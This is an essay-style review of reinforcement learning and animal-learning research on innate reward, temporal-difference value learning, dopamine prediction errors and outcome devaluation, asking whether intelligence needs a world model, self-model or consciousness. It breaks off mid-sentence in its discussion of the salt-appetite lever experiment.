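# Innate reward, learned value, and whether a simple agent can be intelligent without a self-model or consciousness

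## The question and the four distinctions it runs together

Animals are born with some preferences. They have tastes in food from early infancy, and they dislike pain without being taught to. Psychologists call this built-in reward primary reward, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to processes that evolution hard-wired because they mattered for reproductive success. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, gives computer programs something similar. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually changes its behavior to score higher. A designer usually decides what earns the score.

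Some agents of this sort do little more than repeat actions that were rewarded. Others build up knowledge of how their surroundings work. Humans also know a good deal about themselves and have conscious experiences. The question is how much of this an agent needs to be intelligent. In particular, could a fairly simple creature or program, with an inborn reward signal and some way of learning from it, be intelligent without a self-model or consciousness?

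The choice between hardwired reward and learned models involves four different contrasts, and settling one of them leaves the other three open.

### A rat in a T-shaped maze

A hungry rat stands at the foot of a T-shaped maze. It walks up the stem to the junction and turns left or right. The left arm has food and the right arm is empty.

The rat is the agent, the thing that picks actions. The maze is its environment, which it senses and acts on. Each situation the rat can be in (at the foot of the stem, at the junction, in the left arm) is a state.

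Reward is the signal that scores what has just happened to the agent. Here it is 1 when the rat eats and 0 at every other moment. Psychologists often use the word for the food itself. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, whom Singh and colleagues quote, calls rewards "objects or events that make us come back for more". In reinforcement learning the word names the signal, which in an animal comes from its own nervous system. Barto (2012) concludes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the agent, strictly speaking, is only the component of the rat that handles reward-based learning. The rat's hunger, its muscles and the machinery that issues the reward signal all lie outside that component, so they count as part of its environment. For most purposes we can call the rat the agent, but the difference matters when someone asks whether an agent has information about itself.

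Value is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. At the junction the rat has eaten nothing, so the reward there is 0, yet after enough runs the value of turning left is high. The usual way to total up future reward counts later reward for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the next action, r₂ is the reward that follows the action after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, turning left at the junction is worth 1 because food follows at once. Setting off from the foot of the stem is worth 0.9 because the food is one action further away. Turning right is worth 0 if the run ends there. A learning rule moves the rat's estimates towards these values over repeated runs.

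A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. The trained rat's policy includes "at the junction, turn left". Barto compares the simplest policies to the stimulus-response rules of animal learning theory. A policy can be innate, and it need not be based on values. A reward learner is an agent whose behaviour changes during its life in response to reward, as the rat's does.

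### Four contrasts

"Innate" and "learned" describe where something came from. The rat uses an inherited reflex when it jerks its paw away from a pinprick and a learned policy when it turns left at the junction. The learned policy depends on an innate signal that gives eating a reward of 1, so innate reward and learning are compatible. Whether something is innate or learned also does not determine what kind of information the agent has. A chess program has a model of the game even if its programmer typed in the rules, and a rat can learn to attach a high value to "left" without learning a model.

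The second contrast is between two kinds of information, a cached value and a world model. A cached value is a number with no record of which outcome it came from. A world model is information in the agent that is sufficient to predict how its actions will affect the environment. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide a planning agent's model into three parts. Transitions give the chance that a given action will move the agent from one state to another, such as from the junction to the left arm when it turns left. Outcomes are what the agent finds there, in this case food. Utilities are how desirable each outcome is to the animal, which depends on its condition. A pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. The agent chooses by searching forward through the possible paths and adding up the utilities along each.

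Such a search soon takes a lot of computation, since a maze with ten two-way junctions in a row has 1,024 paths. An agent can explore only some of the paths and risk missing a prize, or it can store the result that a full search would have given and look it up when needed. Storing the result is called caching, and methods that rely on caching without learning an explicit model are called model-free. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Pavlovian Reward Learning*, describe model-free learning as gradually building up such stored estimates from past experience. Model-based methods use a model to predict outcomes and evaluate them at the moment of choice.

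Cached values can become outdated when something changes. Suppose the experimenter moves the food to the right arm, then carries the rat by hand into each arm so that it sees the left one empty and the right one full. A rat with a world model can combine this with what it knows about the junction and turn right on its next run from the foot of the stem. A rat with only cached values still assigns a high value to turning left, because it hasn't yet made that turn itself and found the arm empty.

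Daw and colleagues give the actor-critic as an example of a cached system. It is a program in which one part learns the values of states and another learns which action to take in each. Honeybees may be an example of the other side. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, cites work in which bees found their way home after disruptions that should have made simpler methods of navigation fail, though he also calls the wider claim about animal maps controversial. Daw and colleagues place the two methods at the ends of a spectrum, and many systems fall somewhere between them. For example, a program may search a few steps ahead and then use cached values for the rest.

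The third contrast is between a world model and a self-model, which is information about an agent's own body, internal state, knowledge or future behaviour that the agent represents as its own. An agent can have an excellent world model that doesn't include itself. The chess program predicts the positions that would follow from each move without needing information about the computer it runs on, how long it has been playing or what it tends to overlook. A person who writes a shopping list because she expects to forget the milk is using a self-model. The rat's hunger changes what it does, but that alone makes hunger only another input, like the smell of the food, and not something the rat represents as its own. A rat that could work out that it will be hungry again by nightfall would be using information about itself.

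The fourth distinction is between processing information and being conscious. Consciousness here means subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) gives the example of a thermostat, which processes information by detecting heat, although presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. A person smelling coffee also processes information, but there is something it is like for her to smell it. Philosophers call this felt side phenomenal consciousness and distinguish it from access consciousness, the ability to get at information and communicate it. They have long disputed whether either can exist without the other. David Chalmers has suggested that a "philosophical zombie", a being that acts in every way like a person but feels nothing, might be possible. Bennett and colleagues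 argue that it is not, because on their account access consciousness at the human level requires phenomenal consciousness.

The vocabulary of reward makes this contrast easy to miss. Writers on reinforcement learning often compare reward with pleasure and pain, and Bennett and colleagues use "valence" for the attraction and repulsion that natural selection has attached to an organism's states. In the stricter sense, valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience, whereas the number 1 that follows eating is a reward whether or not the agent feels anything.

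*Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) ties consciousness to a system's ability to learn, represent and interpret the causal connections in other systems and in itself. In its simplest form, the definition equates consciousness with understanding one's own actions and internal states. It therefore combines a world model, a self-model and experience. If this is right, a planner that understands itself is conscious, and there is no further question about whether it feels anything. Someone who thinks there is a further question will want an argument that understanding oneself is enough for feeling.

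### Five agents

It helps to put five different agents at the foot of the same maze.

1. A fixed reflex system turns left at every junction because evolution or a designer built it that way. If the food moves to the right arm, it goes on turning left.
2. A learner of cached values tries both arms, ends up with a high number for "left", and follows the number. If the food moves, it needs fresh runs to change its ways.
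3. A planner with a world model predicts what it will find in each arm and chooses by that. News about either arm can change its next turn.
4. A planner that also models itself can take account of its own limits. It may work out that it did not see which arm the experimenter filled this morning, and go and look before it commits itself.
5. A conscious subject is an agent that it is like something to be. Perhaps the food tastes good to it.

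The entries are examples, and their order doesn't imply that each agent needs what the one before it has. The fifth agent, in particular, is defined only as having experiences, so it may plan or simply follow cached values.

The assumption is tempting because well-known lists of this kind look like ladders. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, proposed a tower with four floors, each for a different kind of creature. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error, and Popperian creatures can test an action internally before they risk it. Gregorian creatures borrow what others have discovered, mainly through language. The first three correspond roughly to the reflex system, the learner of cached values and the planner. Dennett's tower has no floor for a self-model or consciousness.

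Godfrey-Smith asked whether evolution built such a tower, meaning a sequence in which one capacity must, or at least always does, come before the next. He found something like one near the bottom, drawing on a 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates. Classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, appears in nearly every group of animals with a left and a right side, including a worm with 302 neurons. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions appears in fewer animals, including bees, crabs and crickets but none of the worms in the survey. If the survey is taken at face value, every animal that can learn in the second way can also learn in the first.

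On Godfrey-Smith's reading, the higher levels of the tower do not seem to form a single sequence, because different lineages combine the capacities in different ways. Bees can map their surroundings, handle abstract relations such as "larger than", and imitate, yet they seem to make no use of a rich notion of cause. Octopuses may map and imitate while making little use of abstraction. In one experiment, two-year-old children invented an action to produce an effect they had only seen happen by other means, but New Caledonian crows failed to do so. Godfrey-Smith cautions that where no report of a capacity exists, it may only be because nobody ran the right test.

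He also gives a reason in principle not to treat the second agent as a stage on the way to the third. An animal completely insensitive to good and bad outcomes could still learn that one event soon follows another, and so gain some knowledge of the world without reward. Bennett and colleagues think that phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness is probably common. If so, some conscious subjects may be rather simple animals.

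### Three claims of necessity

With the terms apart, the question becomes three claims, each of which could be true while another is false:

- Intelligence requires a world model.
- Intelligence requires a self-model.
- Intelligence requires consciousness.

The answer depends on what "requires" means as well as on what counts as intelligent. If intelligence requires a world model, then nothing is intelligent without one, and a single clear counterexample refutes the claim, however odd or rare. The claim also has stronger and weaker versions. It may hold as a matter of logic, because of limits on what any physical system can do, or only for animals that evolved as those on Earth did.

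"Usually comes with" is a claim about frequency, so one exception doesn't refute it. Godfrey-Smith's case of the two kinds of conditioning shows how the two claims differ. Every animal known to learn from the consequences of its actions can apparently be classically conditioned too, yet he sees no reason why an animal could not have one ability without the other. Classical conditioning may be so useful, and require so few resources, that no such animal ever evolved.

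The direction of the claim also matters. *Systems Explaining Systems* calls consciousness the "pinnacle of intelligence". Read literally, this makes consciousness the highest form of intelligence and leaves room for lesser forms without it, so it isn't the third claim, though it sounds close. Bennett and colleagues argue that human-level access consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness. Extending that necessity claim to intelligence in general would take another premise.

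Evidence is a weaker relation still. One trait is evidence of another if finding the first makes the second more probable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 of 100 animal species are conscious, and that some complex form of learning occurs in 40 of the conscious species and 10 of the others. A species picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious. If it turns out to have the learning, the chance rises to 40 in 50, or 80 per cent. The learning is therefore good evidence of consciousness, even though ten species learn in this way without being conscious. The 80 per cent figure comes from counts of these hundred species, so anyone who applies it to a computer program that learns equally well has to give a reason for thinking that the link between learning and consciousness holds there too.

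## Innate reward and the values learned from it

Unlike the fixed reflex system, which inherits its behaviour, the system that learns cached values inherits a reward signal and must learn which way to turn in the maze.

Real animals inherit many behaviours. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest stretches out its neck and rolls the egg back with its bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose often finishes the movement without it. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in nature, call such a sequence a fixed action pattern. It is more elaborate than a reflex, but in both cases the animal inherits the response itself.

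An animal that inherits a reward still has to learn how to get it. Two rats with the same inborn liking for food will learn opposite turns if one grows up with food in the left arm of a maze and the other with food in the right. This combination of inheritance and learning is useful when some facts hold for every generation and others change from one life to the next. Food is always worth having, so evolution can build in a liking for it. The location of food differs between lifetimes but often stays the same within one, so an animal benefits from learning it.

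### How a light comes to be worth something

Primary rewards, such as food, water and escape from pain, work without any training. A secondary reward becomes rewarding because it predicts a primary one. For example, a cat may come to find the sound of a tin opener rewarding because it predicts food. If the sound stops leading to food, it gradually becomes less rewarding. Singh and colleagues identify secondary reward with the learned values of reinforcement learning. An agent that moves into a state of higher value treats the increase as a reward, so it can learn from a good move long before the food arrives.

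Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced the standard rule for learning such values, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the state the agent is leaving, and s′ is the state it enters next.
- V(s) is the agent's present estimate of the value of s, and V(s′) is its estimate for the next state. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V(s).
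- r is the reward that arrives on the way from s to s′.
- γ discounts later reward, as it did in the maze. At 1 there is no discounting.
- α is the learning rate, usually between 0 and 1. It sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error. V(s) is what the agent expected from s onwards. One step later, the agent has received a reward and has an estimate of what is still to come, and r + γV(s′) combines the two. If r + γV(s′) is higher than V(s), things have turned out better than expected and V(s) goes up. The agent can make this update without waiting for the end of the run or remembering everything that led to it.

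Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food arrives. The food gives a reward of 1, and the light and the tone give none. The values of the light and the tone both start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 1. Nothing follows the food, so the state after it has a value of 0.

On the first trial, the step from light to tone produces no error, because the tone has no value yet. When the food comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(tone) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone already has a value of 0.5, so the step from light to tone produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and V(light) rises by half of that, to 0.25.

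| Trial | Error on moving from light to tone | V(light) afterwards | Error when food arrives | V(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, both values approach 1 and both errors in the table approach 0. But if the light comes on at unpredictable moments, its appearance still produces an error near 1, because nothing before it has much value and it raises the agent's expectation from near 0 to near 1. So the error starts out at the food and ends up at the earliest reliable sign of food. If a trained agent gets the light and the tone but no food, the error at the end is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

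### Dopamine as the error signal

In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that the activity of some cells in the monkey brain is much like this error. The cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger, and are found in two regions of the midbrain that connect to areas involved in motivation and action. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single cells with the temporal-difference rule.

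In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, when the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, they fired the burst just after the light instead of after the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment when the juice should have come. In other recordings, juice that arrived half a second early or late triggered a burst, even though the monkey had fully expected juice.

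This closely matches the rule, which gives an error of 1 for unexpected food, 0 for expected food and −1 for missing food. A cell that only detected juice would have kept firing at the juice. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine cells showed these responses, which did not differ between juice and a morsel of apple. A puff of air to the hand did not trigger the same bursts. The rule fits the responses to novelty less well. New stimuli that made the monkey turn and look also set the cells off, usually for only a few presentations, whether or not any reward followed.

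Recordings show that the signal exists, but testing whether animals learn from it requires an intervention. Psychologists already had a suitable test in an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, an experimenter adds a sound to the light and keeps giving the same food. The rat learns little or nothing about the sound. On the temporal-difference account, this is because the light already predicts the food in full, leaving no prediction error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error by using light to activate genetically modified dopamine cells in rats. The rats then learned about the added cue. Other groups found that inhibiting the cells mimicked a negative error.

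An agent can do a fair amount with such a signal and little else. Schultz and colleagues built a simulated creature that looked at blocks of three colours, each with a different amount of reward. It had one adjustable number per colour, and after training the numbers ranked the colours by reward. As the creature shifted its gaze, a rise in predicted reward indicated a good direction to move. The paper calls the result a "cognitive map", but that overstates what the creature had, which was three cached values and the ability to see the blocks. It could not predict what a movement would do to them. Schultz and colleagues also point out that a single number does not identify which stimulus caused the error, so an agent that cannot tell may learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

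#### Challenges to the account

Later evidence has supported some claims of the 1997 account better than others. Experimenters have found error-like dopamine signals in many tasks and species and with several recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa count this among the most replicated results in neuroscience, but they also report that dopamine cells differ according to where in the brain they connect, and that many show no such pattern. The pattern is clearest in cells that connect to the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower front of the brain. Even there, researchers found in 2013 that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, although the simplest version of the rule predicts no error in that case. The rule can produce such ramps if value rises steeply enough near the goal. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* makes that explanation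 harder to defend, because the ramps in its experiment depended on the time between trials and not on the delay between cue and reward.

The strongest recent challenge also concerns the time between trials. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone, with about one minute between trials for one group and about ten for the other. The first group began licking at the tone after 94 trials on average, and the second after fewer than 9. Both took about an hour and a half of training, so over this range, giving the mice a tenth as many trials in the same time did not slow their learning. Dopamine responses to the tone showed a similar pattern, appearing after about 36 trials in the first group and 4 in the second.

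Burke and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly as the first group. Extra chocolate milk between widely spaced trials made little difference, so learning seems to depend on the time between rewards of the same kind. The proportion did not hold when they spaced trials an hour apart. Those mice needed 3.6 trials to learn, compared with a predicted 1.3.

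In the temporal-difference rule, the learning rate α is a free parameter. The rule allows a larger α for widely spaced rewards but does not predict one. Burke and colleagues tried a version in which the wait between trials could acquire value, but no setting they tested reproduced the result. Scaling the learning rate by hand improved the fit, but the model still needed more total training time as the spacing grew.

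Their own model, ANCCR, works backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal updates an estimate of how often the cue comes before the reward, and converts it into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If a tone has preceded 90 per cent of rewards, but tones are twice as common as rewards, the forecast after a tone is 0.9 × ½, or 45 per cent. The overall rates of tones and rewards are updated continuously, but the backward estimate changes only when a reward comes. When rewards are rarer, each update to the backward estimate has to be larger for it to cover the same stretch of past experience, which gives the proportion seen in the mice.

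Qian and colleagues dispute ANCCR. They gave mice extra rewards, which weakened the link between a cue and its reward. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue preceded them, and they took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have generalised between the two cues, so that putting the second cue before the extra rewards protected the link with the first. This is possible, but it adds an assumption, much like those that defenders of the older rule have made to explain ramps.

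*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that bursts of dopamine fit the prediction error well, but when researchers weakened the link between cue and reward, the animals' licking followed the dopamine rather than the learned value. Dopamine may therefore prompt action directly as well as drive learning. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine is also critical to learning about events that carry no reward. If so, at least some dopamine signals reflect errors in predicting what will happen, not only how good it will be.

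Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, still holds that dopamine cells code errors in subjective reward value. The evidence favours this view for simple tasks and for part of the dopamine system. It is much less certain that the brain computes those errors with the temporal-difference equation, and Burke's experiments in mice are evidence against it. Like the prediction-error account, ANCCR starts from outcomes that matter to the animal before any training and explains how a neutral tone comes to predict them.

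### Where the reward comes from

Neither theory explains why sugar water is rewarding. Barto remarks that the mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward signal as given. A programmer can specify that signal for an artificial agent, but animals must have acquired theirs some other way.

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated evolution determine the reward instead of specifying it themselves. Each creature in their artificial world inherited two small neural networks. An evaluation network scored the creature's current situation and stayed the same for life. An action network chose what the creature did, and learning adjusted this network to raise the score. Creatures whose evaluation networks gave high scores to harmful situations tended to die without offspring. Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to last to the end of the simulation with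 both evolution and learning than with either alone.

One might expect evolution to settle on a reward that simply copies its own standard, reproductive success. Singh and colleagues argue that it need not. They define the best reward function as the one that gives an agent the highest expected fitness when the agent spends its life learning from it:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, F(h) is the fitness that lifetime achieves, and E averages over the environments the agent might be born into. The maximum is taken over all the reward functions the agent could have. Since one of these copies fitness, the best reward function does at least as well as the copy. Experiments are needed to find out how much better it does.

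In one simulation, a bird lived for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The bird couldn't see a worm until it stood on the same square. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. A bird rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm in its life, a bird that moved at random ate about 60, and the bird with the best reward function ate about 409.

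That reward function gave some weight to eating (0.147) and far more (0.989) to doing things the bird had not done lately. The novelty score for an action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. An action last taken ten steps ago scored 0.9, and one taken on the previous step scored 0. The bird planned with a learned model that did not account for where it had already looked, so the model kept predicting food in places where food had once been. The bird got stuck when it was rewarded only for eating, but the novelty reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

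A second simulation had food in two boxes, whose positions changed between lifetimes. In one condition the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening a box slightly more than doing nothing while hungry, so the agent "played" with the boxes and had learned the way between them by the time food appeared.

These experiments show that an agent can achieve higher fitness with a reward that differs from fitness than with one that copies it. They are weaker evidence that evolution would find such a reward, because the researchers chose the features the search could use, including how recently the bird had done something. The advantage also comes from the learner's limitations. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only as many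 descendants as possible. No animal has that understanding, so wanting food and sex as well helps animals leave more descendants.

A third source of reward is the body. In homeostatic accounts, an animal has a set point for each thing it needs to regulate, such as water or salt, and reward measures progress towards that set point. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) defines a drive that grows with the distance between the body's current level and the set point. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

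In the simplest case, the drive equals the distance from the set point. If the set point is 10 and the present level is 6, the drive is 4. A drink that adds 3 brings the level to 9 and the drive to 1, for a reward of 3. If the animal is already at 10, the same drink brings the level to 13 and raises the drive from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. If the drive is instead the square of the distance, the drink gives the animal at 6 a reward of 16 − 1 = 15 and an animal at 4 a reward of 36 − 9 = 27, so greater need makes the same drink more rewarding. Dopamine cells in rats show a similar effect. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* that the cells' response to a strong salt solution changes from a dip to a large burst when the body is short of salt.

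### Is a changing reward still hardwired?

On the homeostatic account, evolution fixes the set point and the formula for reward. The reward is therefore hardwired even if the same drink is worth 3 in the morning and −3 after lunch, just as a thermostat is hardwired even though it switches the heating on in January and off in June.

The bird's taste for novelty can be interpreted in the same way. Its rewards depend on its recent actions, so they differ from bird to bird, but the rule that produces them is present from birth. Animals seem to have something similar. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Under Clark Hull's drive theory, which was influential in the mid-twentieth century, such curiosity would be a secondary reward, learned because exploring had led to food. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt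 this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. Exploration also stays rewarding when it leads to nothing, whereas a secondary reward fades.

In one case, learning affects the reward itself. An animal tastes a drink well before the drink reaches its blood, so Duriez and colleagues have their simulated rats compute reward from a taste-based estimate of how the drink will affect the body. This estimate starts at an inborn value and changes with experience. Two rats with the same set point and need could therefore get different rewards from the same mouthful if their experiences differed. The rats inherit the standard by which a drink counts as good, but the reward for any particular drink is partly learned.

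In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question whether reward can be separated from an agent's picture of the world. Standard reinforcement learning defines an agent's states independently of the reward function that scores them. Amir and colleagues think that in living creatures, both the states and the rewards come from the creature's goals. For example, someone trying to cross a busy road needs to attend to the crossing and the signal, while someone at the same kerb who wants a taxi needs to know which cars are taxis and whether they are free. Because their goals differ, they divide the same street into different states.

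They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A "telic state" is a class of distributions that rank equally under the goal. If you only want to walk to the park, all routes that get you there equally reliably fall into one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, that state splits in two, one for routes that pass the café and one for routes that don't. Changing the goal changes both what counts as good and which situations the agent tells apart.

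If this is right, it is too simple to say that the reward signal is fixed at birth and a neutral map of the world is learned later. A defender of innate reward can accept that and ask where the goals come from. Amir and colleagues give the example of a rat that ranks paths to food highest when it is hungry and paths to water highest when it is thirsty. Something has to switch the ranking, and the rat presumably did not learn to care about water by discovering that water served some earlier goal. Many human goals do serve earlier ones, as when someone wants coffee to stay awake and finish a report. But if every goal had to be adopted for the sake of another, the agent could never adopt its first. On this view, a fixed evaluator still ranks at least a few outcomes before the agent has learned anything.

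I find no fault in the reply as far as it goes, but it doesn't go very far.

It shows that an agent needs some standard to begin with, but not that the standard stays the same for life or is a single number. Amir and colleagues cite theoretical work in which some goals cannot be expressed as reward.

Acquired tastes could test whether the evaluator is fixed. Most people dislike coffee at first, and many come to love it. If the taste has become a secondary reward because it predicts feeling alert, the liking should fade after enough decaffeinated coffee. If the liking lasts for years without any other reward to sustain it, experience has probably changed what the drinker finds rewarding in its own right, and the evaluator was less fixed than assumed in the reply.

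## Stored values and models of the world in animal learning

After temporal-difference learning, the light and the tone both have a high value, but neither value indicates whether the reward was food or water. Decades before anyone wrote down the temporal-difference rule, psychologists were arguing about whether animals learn anything more than such values.

### From puzzle boxes to mazes

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a pedal. A cat would claw and bite at everything in reach until it happened to work the catch. On later trials it got out sooner, but the improvement was gradual, and Thorndike saw no sign that the cat had worked out how the box opened. He explained the improvement with the law of effect, which holds that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has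 just done in it. On this account, the cat becomes more likely to pull the loop without having to learn anything about the food outside the box.

Edward Tolman thought rats learned much more than that. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and another group never did. A third group found nothing for ten days, then food from day 11 on. During those ten days the third group entered blind alleys about as often as the rats that never got food. On day 12, after a single meal, its errors fell to about the level of the rats that had always found food.

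Tolman concluded that these rats had been learning the maze all along but had lacked a reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and Tolman called the rats' knowledge of the maze a cognitive map. A defender of the law of effect could reply that getting out of the maze was a small reward that strengthened the correct turns from the first day.

An experiment by Gonzalez and Diamond in 1960 is harder to explain in that way. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the neuroscience of motivation, describes it in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Rats first walked down a corridor to an empty box. The experimenters later put them directly into the same box, which now held food. The next time the rats were in the corridor, they ran. As with the rat carried by hand into each arm of the T-maze, cached values alone would not be enough. To run on that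 trial, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the corridor leads to the box and that the box has food in it. (The corridor might also have looked enough like the box for some of the box's value to carry over.)

### Making the pellets worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a more direct test in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and occasionally received a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and, after the rats ate one of the two kinds, made them ill with injections of lithium chloride. Half the rats came to dislike the earned pellets, and the other half the free ones. All the rats had been ill, so any general effect of illness was the same in both groups. When the experimenters returned the lever, the rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed it less than the others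 did.

This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Suppose that each press earned one pellet and that a pellet was worth 1, so training has brought the cached value of pressing to 1. Illness then makes the pellet worth 0. The rat has not pressed the lever since, so nothing has changed the cached value, which is still 1. A model-based calculation multiplies the chance that a press brings a pellet by what a pellet is worth now:

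value of pressing = 1 × 0 = 0

The rat with only a cached value should press as eagerly as before, and the planner should stop.

Adams and Dickinson delivered no pellets during the test. The next table shows why, using a learning rate of 0.5 for a learner that has only cached values.

| Cached value of pressing | No pellets in the test, either group | Pellets delivered, rats that dislike them | Pellets delivered, rats that still like them |
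|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first press | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one press | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After two presses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

If pellets arrive, the two groups soon differ even if the rats store only a number, because the rats that dislike the pellets learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, the number falls equally fast in both groups, so a difference between them must come from the rats' memory of which pellet the lever produced.

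Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the outcome the animal expects and on how much it currently wants that outcome. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a second test besides devaluation. The experimenter breaks the link between action and outcome, for example by giving the pellets whether or not the rat presses. A habit is an action that continues despite either change.

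The same rat can have both, depending on how much practice it has had. In 1982 Adams found that devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 of them but not in rats that had earned 500. In Byrnes's everyday example, a person at first walks to a shelf because they want the sweets there. After enough trips, temporal-difference learning has passed value back from the sweets to the walk, and the person may set off without having sweets in mind.

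Experiments on the brain support the division between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite studies in which researchers switched off particular parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, or of the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. Depending on the part, the animals' behaviour became more habitual or more goal-directed.

### A lever that predicted salt

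In the devaluation test, the rats ate the pellets and fell ill, so they had a chance to learn that the pellets had become bad. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, removed that chance. They changed an outcome's value by changing the rat's body, and tested the rat before it had tasted the outcome in its new bodily state.

Twelve rats each had a thin tube fitted to squirt liquid into the mouth, because one of the liquids was too salty for rats to drink willingly under normal conditions. It contained 9 per cent salt, about three times as much as seawater. In training, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. Eight seconds later it went back in and the rat got a squirt of the salt solution. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water. A third lever was followed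 by no liquid. The levers served only as signals, since touching them did not affect whether the rat got a squirt.

After at least 50 of these pairings, the rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. Then, one night, the experimenters injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. Laboratory rats get enough salt in their food, so this was meant to be their first salt appetite. Dayan and Berridge point out that hunger would have been less suitable, because a rat finishing a meal has already tasted food while nearly full.

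The next day, the levers came out again but no liquid followed. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, and Dayan and Berridge report that their overall engagement with it rose more than tenfold. The rats were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one, so a general increase in excitement can't account for the change. Over 80 per cent of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good, although they had no salt in their mouths.

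The experimenters didn't give the rats the salt solution again until later that day, and the rats then reacted to it mostly as something pleasant. Some days after that, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever partly repelled them again, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

#### Why stored values are not enough

Suppose training has given the salt lever a cached value of −1. The temporal-difference rule changes a value only when the animal experiences something, and the rat experienced neither the lever nor the salt between the last training session and the test. The value is still −1 when the lever appears, so the rat should back away. Further presentations without salt would produce positive errors, since the rat expects something bad and gets nothing. These errors could raise the value towards 0 but not above it, whereas the rats were strongly attracted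 to the lever from its first presentation in the test.

Whether a world model solves the problem depends on how it assigns value to outcomes. A rat might correctly predict that the lever signals strong salt, then look up how good strong salt has been in the past. All its memories of strong salt are disgusting. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to a search through a tree whose leaves are the values of possible outcomes. This rat's tree has no leaf for pleasant saltiness, so the rat would also arrive at −1 and back away.

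The rat therefore needs two things. It has to predict what is coming (strong salt, and not just something bad), and it needs some way of evaluating that outcome in its present bodily state without having tasted it in that state:

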